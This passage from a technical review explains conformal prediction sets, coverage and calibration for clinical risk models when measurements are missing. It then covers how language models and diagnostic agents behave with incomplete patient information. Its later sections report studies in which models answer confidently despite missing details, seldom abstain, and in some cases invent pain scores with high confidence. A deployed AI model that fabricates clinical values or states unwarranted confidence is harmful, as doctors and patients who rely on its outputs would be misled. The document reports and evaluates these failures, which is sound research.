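A model can also produce a prediction set, which is less precise than a probability. The set is a list of outcomes chosen to contain the true one for a fixed share of patients, such as 90%. The share of patients whose set contains the true outcome is called the coverage. For death in hospital, a set can contain "survives", "dies", both or neither. For a continuous outcome, such as a platelet count, the set is usually an interval.

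### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction builds such sets on top of any trained model. For a yes-or-no outcome and a 90% target, it works as follows.

1. Take n patients with known outcomes whom the developers did not use to train the model.
2. Give each patient a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. A patient with a predicted 20% risk of death scores 0.2 after surviving and 0.8 after dying.
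3. Sort the scores and take the one at rank 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. With 99 patients, this is the 90th smallest score.
4. For a new patient, work out the score that each outcome would produce, and return every outcome whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.7, a new patient with a 20% risk of death gets the set {survives}, because "dies" scores 0.8. A patient with a 40% risk gets both outcomes, because "survives" scores 0.4 and "dies" scores 0.6. With a threshold of 0.3, the same patient would get an empty set.

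The method guarantees at least 90% coverage if the held-out patients and the new patient are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Patients drawn at random from one population are exchangeable. The new patient's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest. The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate, but not if the new patient comes from a hospital with different patients or testing habits.

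The guarantee is also an average over all the held-out samples the hospital might have drawn. Across samples of 99 patients, the true coverage varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. With 1,000 patients, the standard deviation is about 1 point.

### Why coverage does not imply calibration

A perfectly calibrated model can still produce useless prediction sets. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, consider a population in which everyone has a 50% risk. A model that predicts 50% for everyone is perfectly calibrated, but any set with a single outcome is wrong half the time. To keep the overall error at 10%, at most 20% of patients can get a single-outcome set, and the rest must get a set containing both outcomes.

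Coverage can also meet its target when the probabilities are badly wrong. Suppose 8% of patients die and a model gives everyone a 1% risk. The survivors, 92% of patients, all score 0.01, so the threshold is 0.01 and every prediction set is {survives}. Coverage is 92%, although the true risk is eight times the predicted risk.

Some kinds of miscalibration don't affect the prediction sets. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) proves that multiplying every patient's log-odds by the same positive number doesn't change any set, because the scores stay in the same order. Doubling a calibrated model's log-odds would lower its calibration slope from 1 to 0.5, and a hospital that monitored only coverage would not detect this.

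Guarantees are also harder to get for probabilities than for prediction sets. Gupta and colleagues prove that if a model's scores vary continuously, no procedure can guarantee calibration for every possible population, even with unlimited data. Sorting the scores into a limited number of bins makes a guarantee possible, but conformal prediction doesn't need this restriction.

### How average coverage hides a mask group

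Missing measurements make outcomes harder to predict, and a single threshold doesn't account for this. Suppose a model predicts a continuous outcome, and its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 for patients with complete records and 2 for those missing an important test. If each group makes up half of the patients, intervals of plus or minus 2.6 cover 90% of outcomes overall, but 99% for patients with complete records and only 81% for the others.

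*Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* (Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues, 2023) proves that filling in missing values and then applying conformal prediction keeps average coverage at its target, whatever the reason for the gaps and for nearly any imputation method. Its simulations show that the same procedure covers too few patients when many of their values are missing, even if the model receives the mask as an input. In a simulation with ten measurements, *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (Fan, Park and colleagues, 2025) found average coverage of 90.6% but only 61.8% for the worst of the 1,024 masks.

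The simplest fix is to calculate a separate threshold for each group, using only held-out patients in that group. In the example above, the intervals would be plus or minus 1.6 for patients with complete records and plus or minus 3.3 for the rest, and each group would have 90% coverage. The proof is the same as before, applied within each group, so it requires the held-out and new patients in a group to be exchangeable but assumes nothing about why the values are missing.

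However, each group needs its own held-out patients. At a 90% target, a group with fewer than nine has no usable threshold because the required rank is higher than the number of scores. The method must then return every possible outcome. Ten measurements give 1,024 possible masks, many of which will have fewer than nine patients.

No method can avoid this problem without further assumptions. Zaffran, Josse and colleagues (2024) prove in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Missing Covariates* that a method which guarantees coverage for every mask, in every possible population, must usually return uninformative sets for masks that are rare relative to the sample. If hardly anyone in the data has a certain mask, the data cannot rule out that such patients are completely unlike everyone else. Informative sets become possible if the gaps are unrelated to the measurements and the mask adds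 no information about the outcome once all the measurements are known. Making only one of these assumptions is not enough.

### Deleting values to match the new patient

Zaffran and colleagues (2023) make both assumptions, which lets them use patients from other mask groups. Suppose a new patient lacks lactate and creatinine. The "exact" version of their method takes every held-out patient who is missing no other measurements, deletes any lactate and creatinine values they have, fills in the gaps and calculates a threshold from the resulting scores. It excludes a held-out patient with no blood pressure reading, because the new patient has one.

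With many measurements, this can exclude nearly all the held-out patients. The "nested" version keeps them all. If a held-out patient has no blood pressure reading, it temporarily deletes the new patient's reading too when comparing the two. This version tends to produce wider intervals than necessary, and its guarantee also requires that uncertainty never shrink when more values are missing.

Zaffran and colleagues tried both versions on 28,855 trauma patients in a French critical care database. They predicted platelet levels on arrival from seven measurements, with 7% of values missing on average. Compared with ordinary conformal prediction, both versions brought coverage closer to 90% for each mask the researchers examined and shortened the intervals on average. But the researchers examined only masks with more than 200 patients, so the results don't cover the rare masks for which borrowing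 matters most.

Like the deletion tests described earlier, these methods cannot reproduce doctors' unrecorded reasons for skipping a test. In the 2024 paper's simulations, a more flexible version kept its coverage under MAR, and under MNAR when the mask added no information about the outcome beyond the complete measurements. When the mask did add information, coverage failed unless the imputation was accurate enough. *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data* (2025) likewise proves coverage for each mask only under MCAR, although its simulations suggest its methods also work under MAR and MNAR.

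Fan, Park and colleagues aim for coverage under all three mechanisms. Their method fills the gaps in held-out records with random draws, then deletes the measurements the new patient lacks, so all the records have the same mask. The held-out patients may still differ from patients who really have that mask, so the method gives more weight to the held-out patients who resemble them. The weights are density ratios, as in the previous section, but they depend on the outcome as well as the recorded values.

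Fan and colleagues prove that this gives 90% coverage for every mask if the weights are exactly right. With estimated weights, coverage can fall below 90% by up to the total variation distance between the reweighted patients and the real ones, which is the largest difference between the two populations in the probability of any event. This is consistent with the impossibility proof because a hospital has too few patients with a rare mask to estimate the weights well.

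In a simulation with 100 measurements, the weighted method covered about 88% of patients. A variant that uses the weights to decide which held-out patients to keep covered 91%. In the simulation with ten measurements, leaving out the weights lowered coverage for the worst mask only to about 89%, so most of the improvement over plain imputation seems to come from matching the masks. The mask added no information beyond the complete measurements in any of these simulations, so they do not test what happens when a doctor reacts to something outside the record.

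*Beyond Imputation* (Fan, Vo and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, has a more modest guarantee that is easier to use. The method uses decision trees that accept missing values to learn a threshold that varies with the record and its mask. One version guarantees coverage among all patients who lack lactate, all who lack creatinine, and so on for each measurement. This requires exchangeability but no assumption about why values are missing. Another version guarantees coverage for each mask that appears in the held-out data. The guarantee for every possible mask is only approximate.

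The approximate version was tested on predicting length of stay in intensive care, with 1,000 held-out patients and 2,331 test patients, who had 50 different masks among them. Averaged over masks, coverage was less than half a percentage point below 90%. Coverage fell below 85% only for masks that appeared an average of one or two times in the held-out samples.

### Testing separate thresholds across hospitals

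All these guarantees assume that the held-out and new patients come from the same population. At the invented Hospital A, where doctors test the patients who worry them, 5.9% of untested patients die. A separate threshold for that group gives every member the set {survives}, with 94.1% coverage. At Hospital B, which tests at random, 12% of untested patients die, so the same sets cover 88%. The predicted risk for untested patients at Hospital B is less than half the true risk, but coverage is only slightly below target.

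You et al. tested how well separate thresholds carry over to new sites in real data. They used logistic regression, gradient-boosted trees and a small neural network to predict death in hospital from first-day intensive care records. One dataset had 106,488 eICU records from 82 hospitals, and the other had 58,879 MIMIC-IV patients from six care units of one hospital.

The team split the sites into four sets for training the model, choosing a measurement, calculating thresholds and testing. They repeated this with ten splits of the eICU hospitals and 18 splits of the MIMIC-IV units. Each time, they chose the measurement whose missing rate varied most between sites. In eICU, this was urine output in half of the splits and the day's highest bicarbonate level in the others. They then calculated one threshold for patients with that measurement and one for patients without it. Choosing the measurement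 at separate sites avoids using the same outcomes twice.

The table shows coverage gaps in percentage points. Each gap is the larger of the two groups' deviations above or below 90%. For the wider panel, the gap is the largest deviation across patients with and without each of 83 to 106 measurements in eICU and 46 to 56 in MIMIC-IV.

| Data and model | Chosen groups: one threshold | Chosen groups: split by missingness | Chosen groups: split by risk | Wider panel: split by missingness | Wider panel: split by risk |
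|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, logistic regression | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 11.3 | 4.4 |
| eICU, boosted trees | 2.9 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 11.6 | 2.0 |
| eICU, neural network | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 7.9 | 4.5 |
| MIMIC-IV, logistic regression | 8.3 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 12.4 | 5.8 |
| MIMIC-IV, boosted trees | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 7.9 | 4.2 |
| MIMIC-IV, neural network | 5.8 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 6.5 |

Splitting by missingness reduced the gap on the chosen groups in all six cases, by 0.34 to 3.13 points. The 95% interval excluded zero in every case except the boosted trees in eICU, where the split changed the prediction sets of only about 1% of patients. The reduction there came from less overcoverage, and the average shortfall below 90% coverage stayed at 1.7 points.

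Splitting patients into thirds by predicted risk did better on the wider panel in all six cases, and on the chosen groups in five. This risk split produced larger sets than the missingness split for the boosted trees and the neural network, but slightly smaller ones for logistic regression. For the boosted trees in eICU, the average set contained 1.03 outcomes with the risk split and 0.95 with the missingness split. An average below 1 means some sets were empty. But the risk split does not guarantee coverage for patients who lack a measurement, and its groups change whenever developers update the model that defines them.

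Predicted risk may work well here partly because prediction sets for a yes-or-no outcome depend only weakly on the mask. Among patients with the same predicted risk below 50%, the ideal threshold for a mask group changes only when the group's death rate crosses 10%. For example, if patients with a predicted risk of 20% have a true risk of 2% when tested and 8% when untested, both groups need the same threshold, even though the prediction is too high for both.

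### Why the gains shrink within hospitals

Those gaps are for patients pooled from all the test hospitals. When You and colleagues calculated the gap separately in each of 76 eICU hospitals and averaged the results, the missingness split reduced it by 0.45 points for logistic regression and 0.04 for the neural network, and increased it by 0.23 for the boosted trees. None of these differences was statistically distinguishable from zero after adjustment for multiple comparisons, so the increase is not good evidence that the split does harm.

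Pooled and within-hospital results can differ because pooling gives hospitals different weights for each group. Let w_h be hospital h's share of all test patients, p_hg the share of its patients who belong to group g, and e_hg that group's coverage at the hospital minus 90%. Over all hospitals, the group's share is p̄_g = Σ w_h p_hg. Hospital h therefore supplies a fraction w_h p_hg / p̄_g of the group's patients, and

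pooled error = Σ w_h × (p_hg / p̄_g) × e_hg.

This is a weighted average of a product, which equals the product of the two averages plus their covariance. The average of p_hg / p̄_g is 1, so

pooled error = Σ w_h e_hg + Cov(p_hg / p̄_g, e_hg),

where the covariance also uses the weights w_h. It is zero if the group makes up the same share of patients everywhere. It is positive if coverage is better where the group is common.

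For example, hospitals C and D are the same size, and 80% of patients at C and 20% at D lack lactate. The sets cover 95% of these untested patients at C and 75% at D. Relative to the 90% target, the errors are +5 and −15 points, which average −5. The ratios p_hg / p̄_g are 1.6 and 0.4, and their covariance with the errors is +6. The pooled error is therefore −5 + 6 = +1, and pooled coverage is 91%, even though one in four untested patients at D has a set that omits the true outcome.

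Errors can also cancel when the weights are equal. You et al. construct an example with two hospitals of equal size, each with as many tested as untested patients.

| | Coverage, tested patients | Coverage, untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 80% | 100% |
| Second hospital | 100% | 80% |
| Both together | 90% | 90% |

The separate thresholds achieve exactly 90% coverage in each group, as guaranteed, but coverage is off by 10 points in every group at every hospital. If the first hospital instead supplies 80% of the patients, separate thresholds look worse than a single one, with a pooled gap of 6.0 points against 5.2. Within hospitals they are better, with an average gap of 10.0 points against 10.8. These values are exact for the invented populations, so the reversal is not due to chance.

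To find out which effect mattered in eICU, the team compared the two methods in three ways, using only hospitals with patients in both groups. The table shows how much splitting by missingness changed the gap, in percentage points. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Model | Pooled patients | Same hospital weights for both groups | Gap calculated within each hospital, then averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
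| Logistic regression | −2.08 | −1.78 | −0.72 |
| Boosted trees | −0.52 | +0.19 | +0.20 |
| Neural network | −1.24 | −0.77 | −0.07 |

For the boosted trees, the improvement disappears when both groups use the same hospital weights, so the covariance explains the reversal. For the other two models, most of the loss comes in the last step, where overcoverage at one hospital no longer cancels undercoverage at another. A hospital deciding whether to adopt separate thresholds therefore needs coverage figures by site, just as it needs calibration curves by site.

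### Sets that miss the patients who die

Coverage can also be very uneven between outcomes. With thresholds split by missingness, the boosted trees' prediction sets in eICU included the true outcome for 89.5% of patients overall, 97.0% of survivors and only 16.1% of patients who died. Of all patients, 93.5% got the set {survives}, 1.7% got {dies} and 4.8% got an empty set. Fewer than 11% of the test patients died, so sets can miss most deaths and still come close to the 90% coverage target.

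The scale of the predicted probabilities strongly affects which patients the sets miss. When You and colleagues multiplied every patient's predicted odds by 4 and recalculated the thresholds, coverage of deaths rose to 59.3%. When they divided the odds by 4, it fell to 2.4%. Overall coverage stayed between 89.4% and 89.6%, and the AUROC did not change. Label shift causes the same kind of error in predicted odds, so the error would not show up in overall coverage or the AUROC.

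The logistic regression covered 88.5% of deaths under the same procedure. The team had trained it with extra weight on patients who died, which normally makes predicted risks too high, so its better coverage of deaths does not show that it was better calibrated.

One repair is to calculate a separate threshold for each outcome, using held-out patients who died for "dies" and held-out survivors for "survives". This works without knowing a new patient's outcome, because the method compares each possible outcome with its own threshold. It raised coverage of deaths for the boosted trees in eICU to 90.3%, and 24.6% of patients got a prediction set containing both outcomes. The guarantee for each outcome would also hold at a new hospital under pure label shift, where the death rate changes but the distribution of records within each outcome stays the same.

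But the sets still missed every death among the third of patients with the lowest predicted risk. You and colleagues therefore calculated six thresholds, one for each combination of outcome and risk third. Coverage of deaths was then 90.8% in eICU and 90.6% in MIMIC-IV overall, and 91.6% and 89.2% in the lowest-risk third. Some thresholds were based on very few deaths, with a minimum of 16 in eICU and 11 in MIMIC-IV.

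The drawback was that the prediction sets for 63.7% of eICU patients and 61.1% of MIMIC-IV patients contained both "survives" and "dies". Such a set always includes the true outcome but gives a doctor no information. A calibrated probability would still distinguish a patient with a 2% risk from one with a 30% risk when both get that set.

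## Language models and agents that work from incomplete patient information

The risk models in earlier sections return a number for every patient, but a language model returns text, so anyone checking its calibration first has to get a probability from it. The several ways to do this can give very different probabilities for the same patient.

### Getting a probability from a language model

The simplest way to get a risk estimate from a language model is to ask for a risk of death between 0 and 1 in the prompt and have software read the number from the reply. This works with any model, and a doctor using the model would see the same number. However, the number's meaning depends on the prompt. The prompts in *MeDxAgent* (2026), a system in which ten simulated physicians assess a patient, define a confidence of 80 to 90 as a strong clinical picture with supporting objective evidence. That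 scale grades the evidence and has no stated connection to how often such diagnoses are right.

Token probabilities are an alternative to a model's stated confidence. A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picking one. If the prompt demands a one-letter answer, an analyst can take the probabilities of A, B, C and D and rescale them to add up to 1. Some companies do not release these probabilities. Token probabilities also measure how likely the model is to write a letter, which need not match its stated confidence. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) compared the two measures on exam questions with no right answer among the options. For Llama-3 8B, a small open model, stated confidence averaged 97%, while token probability averaged 28%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 86% and 88%.

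An analyst can also estimate a probability by running the same prompt many times. If 14 of 20 replies name pneumonia, the estimate is 70%. The estimate depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the replies are. At a temperature of zero, all 20 replies would be practically identical and the estimate would be 0% or 100%. Some researchers average the probabilities stated in several replies. If a hospital tests the average of five replies but shows doctors only one, it has tested a different system from the one it uses, as can also happen with multiple imputation.

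A model's confidence in its diagnoses is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the diagnoses it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Some recent models come fairly close to this on questions outside medicine. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), GPT-5 had an ECE of 0.067 and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.069, compared with 0.053 for a human tester. These results don't show how well the models are calibrated on incomplete patient records.

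### Coronary-care patients with missing tests dropped, marked or explained

A regression model that uses lactate has an input for it even when nobody measured it. Software that turns a record into a prompt for a language model usually writes one line per result, so if lactate wasn't measured, the prompt doesn't mention it. The model could in principle detect the omission, but *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness* (Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi, 2025) cites experiments in which language models struggled to identify text that researchers had removed, and did better when a placeholder marked the gap.

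Their own study covered 500 emergency admissions to a coronary care unit, taken from the MIMIC-IV database. The prompt listed results from the first 48 hours and asked for the risk of death during the stay. The team tested four sizes of Qwen-3, an open model, from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, and collected five replies per patient. They used four versions of the prompt:

- **Dropped:** tests without a result do not appear.
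- **Marked:** they appear as "Not measured".
- **Marked, asked why:** the prompt also asks the model to consider why they are missing and whether that is informative.
- **Marked and explained:** the prompt instead tells the model that a missing value reflects a clinician's decision that the patient is stable, and that it should treat the absence as protective.

The table gives the log-loss for each version, with the ECE from the paper's appendix in parentheses. Lower is better for both.

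| Model size | Dropped | Marked | Marked, asked why | Marked and explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 1.069 (0.544) | 1.047 (0.539) | 0.878 (0.470) | 0.836 (0.446) |
| 8B | 0.618 (0.318) | 0.633 (0.328) | 0.609 (0.316) | 0.507 (0.245) |
| 14B | 0.533 (0.260) | 0.534 (0.260) | 0.568 (0.283) | 0.426 (0.177) |
| 32B | 0.595 (0.297) | 0.572 (0.285) | 0.644 (0.336) | 0.489 (0.225) |

Marking the missing tests made little difference on average, although it raised some patients' predictions and lowered others'. Asking the models to work out for themselves what the missing tests meant helped the smallest model but made the two largest worse, because larger models tended to raise their risk predictions in response. Only explaining the meaning to them helped at every size. Gemma, a 27-billion-parameter model from Google, showed the same pattern, and its ECE fell from 0.332 with the tests dropped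 to 0.237 with the explanation. MedGemma, a version with extra medical training, improved less, from 0.338 to 0.310.

Even the best of these results, a log-loss of 0.426, is poor. Giving every patient the average risk would have produced a lower log-loss if fewer than about 15% of them died, which is plausible for coronary care. Kobayashi and colleagues intended their comparison model, a logistic regression with missingness indicators, as a well-calibrated baseline, but its ECE of 0.276 is too high for that purpose.

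It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from using the mask. Underestimates can add at most the overall death rate to the ECE, so an ECE of 0.26 must include substantial overestimates unless a very large share of patients died. Any instruction that lowered the predictions would then have helped, even one that didn't mention missing tests. Some evidence suggests the models did use the mask, since the explanation tended to help the same patients whose predictions improved when the logistic regression received missingness indicators. Telling the model only that most of these patients survive would have been a useful control.

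### Worked examples and overconfidence

Kobayashi and colleagues also added 20 or 50 other patients, with their outcomes, to the prompt. With the explanation, adding 50 examples lowered the log-loss of the smallest model (4B) from 0.836 to 0.391 and its ECE from 0.446 to 0.145, the lowest ECE of any Qwen model in the study. The 14B model got worse. Its log-loss was 0.426 without examples, 0.588 with 20 and 0.515 with 50, and its ECE was 0.177, 0.291 and 0.239. The paper concludes that calibration was best with both 50 examples and the explanation, but that holds only for the 4B and 32B models. The 8B model did about equally well without the examples.

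Much of the harm came from predictions for patients who looked very ill but survived. When such a patient resembled an example patient who had died, the model sometimes raised the predicted risk of death to near certainty. Log-loss increases steeply for confident errors. If a patient survives, a predicted risk of 60% gives a loss of 0.9, and a predicted risk of 95% gives a loss of 3.0. A set of twenty example patients contains few deaths, and the models seem to have overgeneralized from those few.

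### An ordering habit written as an instruction

The explanation that helped these models describes how doctors order tests. It would be right at the invented Hospital A, where doctors test the patients who worry them, but at Hospital B, which tests at random, it would make a model underestimate the risk of untested patients. The explanation could do more harm when a result is missing because the test is still pending or the analyzer has broken down.

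Kobayashi and colleagues raise a similar problem with patients who use a chatbot themselves. Someone who types in half of a blood report has left out the rest for reasons unrelated to any doctor's judgment. Kobayashi and colleagues think prompts have an advantage over trained risk models, because a user can rewrite a sentence in the prompt to suit the setting, whereas a trained model's coefficients reflect the habits of its source hospital. This helps, but someone still has to know which sentence is true for that setting. A hospital can find out by repeating Delord's comparison of tested and untested patients for each important test.

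### Training for calibration with CURA

Developers with access to a model's internals can train it for calibration instead of relying on prompts. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *CURA* with three small language models trained on medical text. They trained each model to predict an outcome from a clinical note, then froze it and trained several small classifiers on its embeddings (lists of numbers that represent each note). They averaged the classifiers' predictions.

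CURA adds two terms to the usual training loss. The first compares the model's uncertainty about a patient with the probability it gave to the wrong outcome, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The second moves the prediction toward the event rate among the training patients with the most similar notes. If 30% of those patients died, the target moves toward 30%. This effect is strongest when their outcomes are mixed.

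With BioGPT, one of the three models, CURA reduced the Brier score for death within seven days of discharge from 0.032 to 0.015, and for death within 30 days from 0.064 to 0.038. The AUROC rose slightly in both cases. But only 0.88% of patients died within seven days and 2.87% within 30 days, so predicting the average risk for every patient would have produced Brier scores of 0.009 and 0.028, which are better than CURA's.

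A likely cause is that, during training, all the versions gave extra weight to patients who died, which inflates predicted risks. If the weighting gave deaths and survivals equal total weight, a patient with a true risk of 0.88% would get a prediction of 50%. The neighbor term uses unweighted event rates, so part of CURA's gain may come from undoing this inflation. Adjusting the intercept might have much the same effect, but the paper compares CURA only with methods that average several predictions.

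The safety measure used to evaluate CURA has a related problem. Wang and colleagues count a death as a false reassurance if the predicted risk and the model's uncertainty score were both below 0.1. CURA had the lowest rate of false reassurance on four of five tasks. But a perfectly calibrated model that gave everyone a 0.88% risk would have an uncertainty score of 0.07, so every death would count as a false reassurance.

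The notes came from one hospital, and the experiments did not remove any information from them. The neighbors' event rates reflect what that hospital's doctors chose to test and write down, so CURA would probably be as sensitive to missingness shift as other trained models.

### Exam questions without a right answer

Several studies test whether language models recognize that they lack information. Tahermazandarani and colleagues reported one of the largest changes in calibration, using 500 questions from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance exam questions. GPT-5 answered 82.8% correctly with an average stated confidence of 80.9%, and its ECE was 0.040. They then replaced the right answer to each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option only 19.2% of the time, its average confidence fell to 69.1%, and its ECE rose to 0.600.

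This experiment removed the correct answer option but left the patient data intact, so "insufficient information" did not really describe the problem. A model could work out the right answer and still have no accurate option to choose. The rise in ECE shows that GPT-5's confidence did not adapt to a list without a right answer, which is a different situation from a patient without a lactate result.

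The ECE also exceeds 0.499, the difference between average confidence and the rate of correct choices. That can happen only if GPT-5 was underconfident in some bins, perhaps because it sometimes chose "insufficient information" and stated a low confidence. It is unclear whether low confidence in those cases means doubt about the diagnosis or about abstaining.

Some of the rates for Llama-3 are inconsistent. By the paper's definitions, the abstention rate and the rate of unsupported answers must add up to 1, but they are 0.156 and 0.798. The rate of unsupported answers with high confidence is 0.828, which is higher than the rate of all unsupported answers.

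In another part of the study, the researchers warned the models that the case might be incomplete, although the cases were as complete as before. GPT-5 still answered 82% to 84% of them correctly, so lower confidence would have made its calibration worse. Its confidence hardly changed, and the researchers treated this as a failure.

How often models abstain depends heavily on how the abstention option is worded. *CLEAR* (2026) tested 17 models with options to reject the listed answers, admit uncertainty or ask for help. Models abstained most when they could reject the listed answers, less when they had to admit uncertainty, and least when they had to ask for help. When the only alternative was a single wrong answer, they asked for help 36% of the time on average, less often than random choice would.

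### Deleting findings from cases

*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to find and delete the clinical details that medical exam questions depended on. Annotators who reviewed a sample of the edited questions rated the deleted details 2.4 out of 3 for importance on average, and thought abstaining was the right response in 77.55% of cases. The models abstained in only 13.16% of the cases where the annotators thought they should. When the models did abstain, the annotators agreed 71.43% of the time.

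These percentages are consistent with a sample of 49 labeled cases, where abstention was appropriate in 38 and the models abstained in seven, five of them correctly. If that was the sample, the share of abstentions that were correct (71%) is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 36% to 92%. The share of appropriate abstentions that the models made (13%) is still clearly low, with an interval of 6% to 27%.

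Machcha and colleagues also measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, in which larger prediction sets indicate more uncertainty. Adding an option to abstain enlarged the sets more than deleting key details did. This may be partly because the extra option gives each set one more possible member. Still, deleting essential facts should have made the models much less certain, and it had a comparatively small effect.

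*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested more recent models. The study deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and counted how often each model answered confidently, as if nothing were missing. Language models from four companies judged the replies. A separate test removed the patient's case from 100 exam questions, leaving the question, the right and wrong answers, and an option saying there was not enough information.

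| Model | Confident replies, judged by GPT-5.5 | Confident replies, judged by the other companies' models | Wrongly chose an answer after the case was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 8% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 30% | 17% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 21% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 33% | 15% |

GPT-5.5 looked much safer when it judged its own replies. Two independent clinicians reviewed 50 replies and considered 52% and 70% of them appropriately cautious, while the four judges' figures ranged from 66% to 84%, so the true rates of overconfident replies may be higher than those in the table. However, the deletions were crude. Of the 33 edited messages that Afrasyab checked, 24 broke off mid-word and 14 could still be answered safely.

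Afrasyab describes the results as a calibration failure, but the models in the study were not asked for probabilities. Abstaining is a decision, and the right confidence threshold for it depends on the harm a wrong answer would do. A model that answers when it is 70% sure may therefore be perfectly calibrated.

Two other studies did look at the models' confidence. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026) removed details from patient profiles and found that a model's confidence fell much more when the details were critical for deciding whether the patient suited a trial. Confidence should fall more in that case, but the result does not show whether it fell by the right amount. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) gave models a transcript that contained no information about a patient's pain and pressed them for a pain score. Whether they declined depended on the prompt, and two smaller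 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, invented scores with high confidence.

### Agents decide what is missing

In these studies, researchers decided what the model would see. An agent that asks questions and orders tests makes many of those decisions itself.

If an agent chooses its next question using only what is already in its log, the gaps it creates are not informative. When the agent has not ordered a lactate test, the missing result is no sign that the patient is stable, and the instruction that helped Kobayashi's models would be wrong for this agent. Gaps can still be informative if they were there before the agent started or if they arose because a nurse did not carry out an order.

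In *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an agent called CaRDI that uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each disease when a patient answers "no". A question it has not asked leaves the probabilities unchanged.

An agent's choices affect which records it has to judge. A written case (a vignette) includes the findings that seemed relevant to its writer, while an agent has only the findings it asked for. An agent that rarely asks about medication will often make a diagnosis without knowing what the patient takes, even if every vignette in its evaluation lists the drugs. This is covariate shift, so an agent that is well calibrated on the vignettes may not be well calibrated on the records it gathers itself.

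The CaRDI study compared two ways for an agent to choose questions for simulated patients. One chooses questions to reduce the agent's uncertainty, and the other, CaRDI, chooses them by their expected effect on diagnostic errors. Across 980 patients, the two approaches asked different first questions 61% of the time. They ended up almost equally uncertain on average, but CaRDI was right 3 percentage points more often, so the agents' uncertainty did not reflect the difference in accuracy. In one case, a patient with a cough had viral pharyngitis. The first agent asked about pain, and the patient said yes. The agent became more certain, but its leading diagnosis was wrongly a general upper respiratory infection. CaRDI asked about sweating, the patient said no, and it reached the right diagnosis while remaining slightly more uncertain than before the question.

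More information does not always improve a model's diagnoses. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) followed models through several rounds of the same 20 cases. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 12 correct diagnoses to 16, gaining seven and losing three. Gemini 3 Pro went from 13 to seven, gaining two and losing eight. These numbers are rough because there were only 20 cases, but they show that an agent's accuracy can depend heavily on when it stops gathering information.

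### Evaluating the agent where it stops

An agent can be calibrated after any fixed number of questions and still be overconfident when it commits to an answer. Suppose that after three questions it gives its leading diagnosis an 80% probability for each of 200 patients, and 160 of those diagnoses are right, so it is calibrated at that point. It stops there for 100 patients whose stories fit a textbook pattern and keeps questioning the other 100. The three-question diagnoses are right for 70 patients in the first group and 90 in the second. The agent is therefore overconfident in the answers it commits to after three questions, because it gives them an 80% probability and only 70% are right.

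CaRDI estimates the loss it would incur by committing to a diagnosis now, which combines the chance that its leading diagnosis is wrong with the share of plausible diagnoses it would omit. It then adds a safety margin, calculated by conformal prediction from 441 held-out patients. Under its formal guarantee, the actual loss after any fixed number of questions should stay below the resulting limit for at least 90% of patients. The guarantee is limited because it requires new patients' records to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, but the researchers created the held-out records by asking random questions, while CaRDI chooses its questions and when to stop.

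The loss exceeded the limit when the agent committed for only 6.87% of patients, compared with 37.35% when the researchers removed the margin. The unadjusted estimates may still have been calibrated. If an agent correctly estimates a 20% chance of error, and errors are its only source of loss, the actual loss will exceed 0.2 for 20% of patients. The result comes from simulated patients with 49 possible diseases, so a hospital would have to repeat the check on its own patients.

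An evaluation at the stopping point could work as follows.

1. **Fix the whole agent.** This includes the model, prompts, tools, question limit and stopping rule. A change to any of them can change which records the agent commits on.
2. **Let it gather its own information.** Simulated patients can answer any question, but only as realistically as the simulation allows. Past records cannot supply a test that nobody did. In a silent evaluation on live patients, the agent cannot order anything, so it may stop with less information than it would have in use.
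3. **Ask for a probability when the agent commits.** Log it with the full history and a reason for each gap, such as "never asked", "asked but not answered" or "result pending".
4. **Keep every patient in the results.** Some will reach the question limit, and the agent will hand others to a doctor. A calibration curve for the remaining patients should come with the number it leaves out.
5. **Compare the probabilities with outcomes.** Draw one curve for all commitments, then separate curves by reason for stopping and for important missing tests. If patients have several runs each, resample whole patients for the confidence bands, as with a fixed score.

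The probability a model gives may depend on how the evaluator asks for it. In *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026), a model chooses the next piece of evidence from a menu without seeing any results, and a fresh call to the model then gives a diagnosis and confidence at each stage. The fresh call includes the evidence but not the earlier diagnoses, so the model cannot simply repeat them. However, the resulting probability may differ from the one a deployed agent would act on. An evaluator testing the deployed agent should log the agent's own probability too.

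The scoring method can also hide overconfidence. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) collects confidence at both the provisional and the final diagnosis, so the two stages can be compared. But one of its scores rescales the confidences in each case to add up to 1, so an agent that gives its only diagnosis 30% confidence gets the same score as one that gives it 90%. The paper also plots the unscaled confidences against accuracy, which avoids this problem.

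### A consistency check that needs no outcomes

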